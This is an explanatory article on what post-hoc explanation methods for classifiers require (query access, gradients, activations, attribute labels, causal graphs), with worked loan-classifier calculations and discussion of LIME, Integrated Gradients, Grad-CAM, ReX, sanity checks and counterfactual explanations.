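# What post-hoc explanation methods require: class probabilities and gradients, labelled attributes, or a causal graph

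## What an explanation method can require: access, labels, causal knowledge

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a probability for each class, with the probabilities summing to one. A loan classifier may have two classes, approve and refuse, while an image classifier may have a thousand. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings are learned from examples. A person who reads the formula learns almost nothing about why one applicant got 0.12 and another 0.80. Explanation methods try to provide those reasons.

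Some classifiers produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. A concept-bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts human-readable properties of the input and then computes the class from those properties. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) call such explanations intrinsic and contrast them with post-hoc ones, where a separate procedure is applied to an already trained classifier. Under the definition in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024), a post-hoc method may not modify or retrain the classifier. Auditors, regulators and rejected applicants usually face this restriction, because they did not build the classifier and have no means of changing it.

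Post-hoc explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one input, such as why one applicant got 0.12. A global explanation concerns what the whole classifier responds to across all applicants. "Global" more commonly refers to the classifier's entire mechanism, as in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), but *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an explanation of one entire class.

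Each of these methods requires at least one of four things: access to the classifier, data with labelled attributes, unlabelled data and a generative model trained on it, or causal knowledge about the variables behind the data.

### Access to the classifier

Query-only methods need the least access, because they only submit inputs and read outputs. The amount of output available to them still varies. As Chockler and colleagues point out, a proprietary system may return only the most probable class.

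With gradient access, the user can also compute how fast each class probability changes when any one number in the input changes slightly. With activation access, the user can read the values that the network's layers compute for an input.

Papers usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues count gradients as white-box access, along with weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune. Chockler and colleagues call a method grey-box if it uses the gradient. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use "black-box" in their title but assume that the classifier supplies the gradient of every class probability. So readers can't tell from the label "black-box" alone whether a method will run on a system that only answers queries.

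According to *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), commercial vendors typically offer their models through an interface that returns outputs but does not expose the models' internals, and they do not share their training data. People outside the company therefore cannot apply gradient-based methods to these models.

### Labelled attributes, and a generator that needs none

An attribute is a human-readable property of an input. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) give the example of a classifier that predicts gender from a photograph of a face, and ask how its prediction for a beardless woman would have changed if she had had a beard. The classifier's input is only pixels, which don't come with a record of whether the face has a beard. A person or another classifier first has to label a set of faces with this attribute. Loan applications mostly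 don't need this step, because the columns of the form already have names.

Methods that change an input feature to measure its effect on the output also need the changed input to be realistic, though papers are less likely to list this as a requirement. Careless changes produce inputs that could never occur. Innani and colleagues explain that blanking out a patch of a microscope slide with zeros or a solid colour creates something that is not tissue, which distorts the explanation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is told that he would have got the loan with a negative number of late payments.

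The common remedy is a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic data. A method that changes inputs through such a model is more likely to produce inputs that could exist. Training the model requires no labels, but it does require examples similar to the inputs the classifier receives in use, which an outsider may not have. Anything the generative model fails to learn will also be missing from the explanation. In their abstract, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say their method needs neither attribute labels nor causal knowledge, and they describe the generative model as part of the method.

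### Causal knowledge

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Eating bananas does not affect migraines, so the graph has an arrow from deficiency to banana and another from deficiency to migraine, but none between banana and migraine.

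Suppose she is deficient on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. She then eats a banana on 26% of all days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and about 69% of these banana days are deficiency days. It follows that:

- on days with a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65;
- on days without one, it is about 0.12.

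In confounding, two variables move together because they share a cause, and neither affects the other. Cheryl's banana eating and migraines are related in this way, so anyone who kept a diary of both would wrongly conclude that she should stop eating bananas to prevent migraines.

A structural causal model adds an equation to the graph for each variable. The equation computes the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The model also includes a probability distribution for the noise.

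The equations let us define an intervention exactly. Intervening on the banana, written do(banana = 1), means replacing the banana's usual equation with "banana = 1" and leaving every other equation alone. In the graph, this removes the arrow from deficiency to banana. If somebody hands Cheryl a banana every morning regardless of her potassium, she is still deficient on 20% of days, and her probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability is the same if somebody takes all bananas away. The true effect of the banana is therefore zero, although the diary shows a gap of 0.53.

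The graph shows that deficiency influences migraine but, unlike the equations, not by how much or in what form. This limits the advice people can get from an explanation. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that without the true equations, nobody can guarantee that a recommended action will reverse a decision. With the graph alone, they could still look for actions that succeed with high probability.

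According to *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025), a causal graph can come from data, a domain expert, or a data scientist who simply postulates it, among other sources. Data alone often cannot determine the graph. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same pattern of statistical dependence, and choosing between them takes an experiment or a further assumption, such as which variable comes first in time. Research on advice to rejected applicants often takes the causal model as given. The framework in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) does so, and leaves learning the graph to future work.

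### Light on one requirement, heavy on another

The four requirements vary independently, so a method that needs only query access to the model may or may not also need labels or a causal graph. The table below shows what six methods require. LIME and Integrated Gradients score the parts of a single input. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a chosen attribute. The method in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) searches for the interventions that would turn a refusal into an approval with the least effort.

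| Method | Access to the classifier | Labelled attributes | Causal knowledge | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | queries | no | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients | output and gradient | no | no | no |
| TCAV | activations and gradients | yes | no | no |
| Latent factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | class probabilities and gradient | no | no | yes |
| Causal attribution, Parafita and Vitrià | queries | yes | graph | yes |
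| Minimal interventions, Karimi and colleagues | at least the decision | named columns | graph and equations | no |

Parafita and Vitrià's method accesses the classifier only through its predictions, but it requires attribute labels for every training image, a causal graph connecting those attributes, and a generator that can change them in an image, for example by adding a beard to a face. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method needs no labels or causal graph, but it requires the classifier's gradient.

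On images, LIME depends on a separate algorithm that first cuts the picture into patches. Chockler and colleagues report that LIME's explanations get worse when the patches do not line up with the features that matter. The table has no column for this dependence, so LIME appears there to require almost nothing.

### A loan classifier to calculate with

With a very small classifier, we can check the output of different methods by hand. The classifier here classifies loan applications using two numbers, x1 and x2. Each is the difference from the average applicant's value, so each averages zero.

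- Score: 2·x1 − x2
- Probability of approval: sigmoid(score), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1

One applicant has x1 = −1 and x2 = 0. Her score is −2 and her probability of approval is 0.12.

Each applicant's x2 depends on x1 through the equation x2 = 0.5·x1 + u, where u represents everything else that influences x2 and is independent of x1. For example, x1 could be income and x2 debt, with people who earn more also borrowing more. The causal graph has an arrow from x1 to x2, and arrows from both to the score. Because u is independent of x1, x1 and x2 have no hidden common cause, unlike in the example of Cheryl's diary.

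The first formula is the classifier, which anyone with enough queries, or with the gradient, can work out completely. The second describes the applicants. It can't be recovered from the classifier, which returns an answer for x1 = 3 and x2 = −5 whether or not such a person exists. A list of past applicants would show that x1 and x2 rise together, but not which one affects the other unless we make further assumptions.

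### The claim of 2020

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their method works with "any classifier that admits class probabilities and a gradient" and requires neither labelled attributes nor knowledge of causal structure. They nevertheless call the explanations causal. The method learns a small set of latent factors, which are numbers from which a generative model builds each example, and looks for factors whose changes alter the classifier's output.

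If that works as described, two expensive requirements are gone. But does dropping a requirement remove an assumption, or move it elsewhere?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a causal graph that they drew themselves. It connects the latent factors to the input and the input to the output. In the graph, the factors are independent of one another, which the training procedure encourages. Their independence lets the researchers measure causal influence with mutual information, which in general captures only correlation. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling decisions. The user no longer has to know how income affects debt, but must accept a graph over factors learned by the method.

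Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody can avoid causal assumptions, and that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete explanations. This argument depends heavily on his definitions, because he counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model's prediction. Someone content with a partial answer can therefore accept the theorem without changing their methods. His distinction between questions about the network and questions about the world is more useful here. How a network computes its output is a question about the network's own causal model, whose variables are its layers and outputs, and an investigator with full access can inspect that model directly. But even full access does not let them answer a question about the world, such as why most successful applicants are male.

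A causal assumption can also be easy to justify. Chockler and colleagues' query-only tool covers parts of an image and treats the pixels as causally independent. They point out that covering one part of an image leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. The same assumption would be false for the loan applicants, because changing an applicant's x1 also changes their x2.

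## What the classifier must expose: labels, probabilities, gradients or activations

For the loan applicant with x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, a classifier that returns only its top label shows the user "refuse". If it returns probabilities, the user sees a 0.12 probability of approval. With gradient access, the user also learns that small increases in x1 raise this probability at a rate of 0.21 per unit, while small increases in x2 lower it at 0.105 per unit. Neural networks have a fourth level, the activations inside their layers, which the loan classifier is too small to have.

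### Top label only

Labels alone can reveal a fair amount about the loan classifier. Its label flips where the probability passes 0.5, which is where the score passes zero. The flip comes at x1 = 0 if we hold x2 at 0 and raise x1, and at x2 = −2 if we hold x1 at −1 and lower x2. Querying the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it, so ten queries narrow an interval of width 2 to about 0.002. If we know that the boundary is a straight line, the two flips show that x1 counts twice as much as x2 and in the opposite direction.

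Labels don't show how steeply the probability changes. A classifier with the formula sigmoid(20·x1 − 10·x2) gives every applicant the same label as the original classifier, but the applicant whose original probability was 0.12 would have a probability of practically zero.

Images have too many dimensions for this kind of search. ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built for images, looks for a smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce the original label when a masking value covers all the others. The direct way to find it would be to try every subset of pixels, which is hopeless for a real image, so ReX approximates:

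1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles and submits the 14 versions in which some rectangles are visible and some are covered.
2. It scores each rectangle by the smallest combination that keeps the label and would lose it without that rectangle. A rectangle that is sufficient alone scores 1, and two rectangles that need each other score 1/2 each.
3. It splits the high-scoring rectangles again, and continues until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts score the same. When two rectangles need each other, it keeps one visible while it splits the other.
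4. It repeats all this from 20 random starting splits and averages the scores for each pixel.
5. It starts from a fully covered image and uncovers pixels in order of score until the original label returns. The uncovered pixels are the explanation.

These steps use only the label. In one example, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus, and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, still gives the label "bus". ReX found that the area around the rear tyre was sufficient for that label. The area around the front tyre was sufficient only with a sliver of the rear tyre added.

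One image can have several sufficient sets, and some may expose a fault in the classifier. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extracted several explanations from a tennis photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two of them contained part of the racket. A third contained part of the player's shorts, and ResNet50 gave it a slightly higher probability of "racket" (0.25) than the other two (about 0.23 each). A tool that stopped at the first explanation could have missed the one containing the shorts.

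### Class probabilities

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Create many altered versions, each with a random selection of parts removed. In an image, the removed patches turn grey.
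3. Submit each version and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Choose a limited number of parts, and fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

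Suppose an image has only two patches, A and B. The class probability is 0.8 with both visible, 0.7 with only A, 0.1 with only B, and 0 with neither. The linear model 0.7·A + 0.1·B reproduces all four results, so A gets a weight of 0.7 and B gets a weight of 0.1.

LIME also accepts a yes-or-no output in place of the probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the four results become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the fitted model is 1·A + 0·B, which loses the small contribution of B. More samples would not recover it, because these four versions of the image are the only possible ones.

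*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests an explanation method by changing the features it picks out as important. With only labels, the score depends on how often the label flips and how large the changes were. With probabilities, the score can use the size of the drop in probability instead of the flips, so a change that nearly flips the label also counts. The search for suitable changes to continuous features also uses the probability, because a label gives the search no gradient to follow.

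Ribeiro and colleagues needed only query access to find a serious flaw in a text classifier, which had learned from the headers of messages. The classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction consisted largely of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

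The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches cannot explain the label, since the tone is in every patch. A linear model may also fit badly if the classifier is highly nonlinear near the input, but the user can measure how well it fits the samples.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

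A user who gets probabilities but no gradient can estimate the gradient with forward differences. The user queries the original input, adds a small step h to one input number, queries again, and divides the change in probability by h. Repeating this for every input number takes one query per number, plus one for the original:

- 3 queries for the loan applicant
- 785 for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels
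- 150,529 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels.

With gradient access, a single backward pass computes the derivative of the output with respect to every input feature by applying the chain rule back through each layer.

The estimate also depends on how many digits the classifier returns. With h = 0.01, the estimated rate for x1 is 0.212, close to the true 0.210. But if the service rounds probabilities to two decimals, both queries return 0.12 and the estimate is zero. A step of h = 1 produces a change large enough to show after rounding, but the estimate is then 0.38, far too high because the sigmoid gets steeper over that step.

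Query-only methods for images mostly work with patches instead of individual pixel values. A few dozen patches need far fewer queries than 150,528 pixel values, but the explanation can be no finer than the patches.

### Gradients, and what saturation does to them

The slope of the sigmoid at probability p is p·(1 − p). For the applicant this is 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Multiplying it by the weights 2 and −1 gives a gradient of about (0.21, −0.11).

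An applicant with x1 = −3 and x2 = 0 has a score of −6 and a probability of 0.0025. Her gradient is (0.005, −0.0025), about 43 times smaller than the other applicant's, although the classifier uses the same weights for both. Her output is saturated, meaning it has flattened out, so small changes to a feature have almost no effect, even if that feature pushed the output there.

Access to the score before the sigmoid would solve the problem here, because the score's gradient is (2, −1) for everybody. It doesn't help when the flat part is inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives x no credit for an output that x alone determines.

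Their answer, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The baseline stands for the absence of any signal, for instance a black image. Input number i gets the attribution

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where F is the classifier's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

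The attributions always add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. With the average applicant (0, 0) as the baseline, the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and x1 gets an attribution of −0.38. For the saturated applicant, x1 gets about −0.50, so its effect is now counted even though the output is flat around that applicant.

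In practice a sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value. Twenty steps give −0.373 for the loan applicant, compared with the exact value of −0.381. Each step needs one gradient, so estimating the gradients by forward differences would take about 3 million queries for one colour image at 20 steps, and 45 million at 300.

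The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x2 gets an attribution of zero, because the applicant's x2 equals the baseline's. With (0, 1), x1 gets −0.30 and x2 gets +0.15. Both results are correct relative to their baselines, but the classifier's gradient does not determine which baseline to use.

Integrated Gradients helped Sundararajan and colleagues find errors in two networks. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the word "charles" pushed the output towards "yes/no question". In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This pattern led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

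In the vocabulary of Chockler and colleagues, Integrated Gradients is a grey-box method, and so is the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.

### Activations

Grad-CAM reads the activations of a convolutional network, a type of image network whose layers scan for patterns and keep track of where they occur. Each channel of such a layer produces a feature map, which is a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image that channel's pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, because it combines fairly abstract patterns with some remaining information about position. For class c, they first compute a weight for each feature map A^k:

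α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A^k_ij

Here y_c is the score of the class before the network converts scores into probabilities, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average gradient of the class score over the feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k × A^k)

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with two cells each, left and right. The first map contains 3 and 0 and has weight 0.5. The second contains 0 and 4 and has weight −0.2. The weighted sums are 1.5 on the left and −0.8 on the right. Setting the negative sum to zero gives a final map of 1.5 and 0, so only the left half of the image is highlighted.

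For the VGG network, the map is blurry because its grid has only 14 × 14 cells, but computing it takes just one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region and comparing the box with the object's true position. On the ImageNet photographs, 56.5% of the boxes for the network's top class were wrong, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. An older method, CAM, got 57.2% wrong and required changing and retraining the network. These rates include the 30.4% of images that VGG misclassified.

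A test like this measures whether the map locates the object. If the network relied on something else in the picture, a correct explanation would count as an error.

### More access, and not always better maps

Chockler and colleagues compared all four methods on the same photographs. They ranked the pixels by each method's scores, uncovered them in that order, and measured how much of the image was visible when the network first gave the original label again. The table gives the average share uncovered in ImageNet photographs for three networks (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional), along with the approximate time to produce one map.

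| Method | Access | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | top label | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 4 s |
| LIME | probabilities | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 4 s |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 3 s |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | almost none |

ReX, the method with the least access to the classifier, needed the smallest part of the image on every network. This is partly because the measure suits ReX, which is built to find small sufficient sets, while Integrated Gradients was designed to divide up a change in output. ReX's developers also ran the comparison themselves.

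Another common measure is how quickly the class probability falls as pixels are deleted, starting with the highest-ranked. On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.18 and ReX scored 0.34, where lower is conventionally better. Chockler and colleagues reject this measure because an image can contain several sufficient sets, and the probability falls more slowly for a map that finds all of them. The objection is reasonable, but it means that the ranking of the methods depends on which measure one accepts.

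Two other results in the table depend less on this dispute. Grad-CAM did well on both convolutional networks but worst of all on the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. So a method that relies on a network's internals can stop working well when the architecture changes. The choice of layer may also matter, since Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gets worse at separating classes in the earlier layers of a ResNet.

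The running times of query-only and gradient methods are also close. On a current graphics card, the query-only tools ReX and LIME take about one second longer than Integrated Gradients, whereas in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. Lacking gradients is a small disadvantage for users who own the hardware and need only patch-level explanations, but a larger one for those who pay for each query or need a value for every pixel.

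### Classifiers without a usable gradient

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require a gradient, which rules out some widely used classifiers, such as decision trees and random forests. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each input, and a random forest averages the results of many trees. Their outputs are constant between the tests' thresholds and jump at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

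Integrated Gradients does not solve the problem of zero gradients in decision trees. Suppose a tree outputs 1 (approve) when x1 is above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. Between the baseline x1 = 0 and an applicant at x1 = −1, the output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient is zero everywhere along the line except at the jump, where it is undefined. The attributions therefore sum to 0, when they should sum to −1, the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of this property, called completeness, does not apply to trees because it assumes a continuous function.

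O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method would have the same problem, because it uses the classifier's gradients to adjust its generative model step by step. With a forest, the part of the objective that measures influence on the classifier would not indicate which way to adjust the model. LIME avoids this problem, and in 2016 it explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples.

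Text causes a different problem because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Even if the network is smooth inside, gradients exist only for embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore use embeddings filled with zeros as the baseline, and acknowledge that this baseline does not correspond to any valid text. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. A user who can only submit strings cannot reach the embeddings, so in practice, computing gradients for text requires access to the inside of the model.

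Open-ended generators, such as chatbots and translation systems, have no fixed set of classes like "approve" and "refuse". They produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a user can treat one token as the class. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a translation system and found, for example, that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 integration steps because the network was so non-linear. This approach gives a separate explanation for each output token, which suits a translation. Someone who wants to know why a system wrote a whole paragraph would first have to choose a single number to represent that paragraph.

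### Do gradient maps depend on the classifier?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing without explaining the classifier, since an edge detector also produces a recognisable bird and doesn't use the classifier at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests to distinguish maps that depend on the classifier from those that don't.

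The parameter test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The label test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network has memorised its examples without learning what a bird, for example, looks like. If a method produces the same map for either of these networks as for one trained normally on the correct labels, the map cannot help anyone find errors in the classifier.

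Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues chose Guided Backpropagation to combine with Grad-CAM because its images were generally less noisy than those of the alternative they tried. Adebayo and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust visual criteria like this one.

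Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the ranking of the pixels remained similar to the original, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The formula partly explains this, since it multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. The loan applicant's x2 equals the baseline value of 0, so its attribution is 0 whatever the weights are. Likewise, the black background of an image stays black in the map, and the outline of the object remains visible.

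Later experiments partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to randomizing the weights. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation, arguing that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a bird, a good map and a useless one may both show a bird. The experiments therefore used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to recognise the digit, one trained to recognise the shape, and a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted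 the object that mattered to each trained network, and these maps differed visibly from the random network's maps.

So a method that fails the original test may still depend on the classifier in some circumstances. Separate evidence against Guided Backpropagation comes from an example by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same for a photograph containing both animals. Even if a method's maps change with the network, they may do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

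Researchers still use the parameter test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer called HiT and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model actually uses. The test doesn't show this, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

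### A limit on what attributions can show

Completeness looks like a strength of Integrated Gradients, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that it makes some questions unanswerable. Consider two classifiers with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2:

- Classifier A rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 between the baseline and the input.
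- Classifier B rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to 0.5 at x = 2.

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5 in both cases. A user who reads this as "raising x will raise the probability" would be right about A but wrong about B, where the probability is already falling as x increases. The plain gradient distinguishes the two cases because it is +0.25 for A and −0.5 for B.

The theorem extends this to many features. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that if a classifier adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) both qualify. Suppose a user must decide from the attributions whether the output rises or falls with a feature. A user who ignores them and answers "falls" with probability q is right about falling classifiers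 with probability q and about rising ones with probability 1 − q, which add up to 1. Under the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the classifiers in question.

It has two main conditions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the family of classifiers must be flexible enough to behave differently near the input than further away. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

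Trained networks are not chosen to mislead anyone, so this worst-case result may not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give results for averages over a family of polynomial models, and report experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, where complete and linear methods were also unreliable. The plain gradient was often more reliable for questions about small changes, though it can mislead about larger ones.

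*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also contains an impossibility result, under what it describes as the opposite assumption. It finds that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where single scores fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing it directly with repeated queries. For the loan applicant, raising x2 from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.08, so x2 affects the prediction even though its Integrated Gradients attribution is zero with the average applicant as baseline. This test requires two queries and no gradients.

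### Hosted models

The owner of a deployed model decides which of these levels of access outsiders get. If they get only outputs, as with most commercial services, the methods they can still use depend on how detailed those outputs are.

Log-probabilities are more useful than rounded probabilities because they preserve differences between very small numbers. For the saturated loan applicant, the probability rises by only 0.005 per unit of x1, while its logarithm rises by about 2. If a language model returns log-probabilities for its tokens, a user can delete or replace words and measure the effect precisely, as LIME does. The user can't estimate gradients by forward differences, though, because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

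An outside evaluator could still use gradient-based methods on such a service if the owner computed the gradients on its own servers and returned the results without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators need this kind of deeper access for a rigorous audit, but queries are enough for some questions, such as whether one word changed one answer.

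## Counterfactual explanations from probabilities, gradients and a generative model

A counterfactual explanation is a second input, close to the original, that the classifier puts in a different class. For example, a woman refused a loan might learn that she would have got it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions in general. People don't need to understand the classifier to use them, and companies can provide them without publishing its internals.

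### The nearest approved applicant

To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the classifier's output, y′ is the output the user wants, and d measures distance. The number λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close to x. The search finds the best x′ for one λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is near enough to y′.

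For the loan applicant at (−1, 0), let y′ be 0.5, the decision boundary, and let d be the squared straight-line distance. If p is the probability of approval at x′, the gradient of the objective is

2λ·(p − 0.5)·p·(1 − p)·(2, −1) + 2·(x′ − x)

The factor p·(1 − p)·(2, −1) is the classifier's gradient. With λ = 10, and steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the search runs as follows:

1. At the start p is 0.12, the distance term is zero, and the gradient is (−1.6, 0.8). A step against it leads to (−0.84, −0.08), where p is 0.17.
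2. The distance term now pulls back a little. The next step leads to (−0.69, −0.16), where p is 0.23.
3. The steps shrink until the two terms balance near (−0.41, −0.30), where p is 0.37.

This applicant would still be refused, so λ has to rise. At λ = 100 the search ends at p = 0.48, and for larger values of λ it approaches (−0.2, −0.4), where the score is zero. The change needed to reach that point, (+0.8, −0.4), is the shortest path to the boundary.

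The nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. If x1 and x2 vary equally, the nearest counterfactual becomes (+1, 0), at a distance of 1, compared with 1.2 for (+0.8, −0.4). Two people could therefore give different but correct explanations of the same refusal by the same classifier. Both explanations also assume that x1 can change without affecting x2, which would be inconsistent with a causal graph for these applicants.

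The search needs no data beyond what is used to compute the distance. With two inputs, it doesn't need gradient access either, because three queries per step are enough to estimate the gradient. But it can propose nonsensical changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search set race to −1, although the data contain only 0 (white) and 1 (black). With race restricted to those two values, it proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The search gave a believable answer, a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, only after they also adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature.

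In the same experiment, when race was restricted to 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a black student changed the student's race to white. This exposed a bias in the network, whose predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the output.

### On images, the nearest counterfactual is invisible

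Three columns are easy to check for impossible values, but images are not. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and gives a photograph a score of −2. Moving every pixel by 0.00066 in the direction of its weight brings the score to zero. This change is about a sixth of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so nobody could see it. Neural networks aren't linear, but tiny changes to many pixels can add up in a similar way.

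Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations and usually study them as attacks. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that, on images, their search is the same procedure as the one used to find adversarial perturbations. They suspected that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and thought researchers would need to describe that space better before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

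Such a perturbation solves the search problem and shows how fragile the classifier is, but it doesn't show a person which visible features matter.

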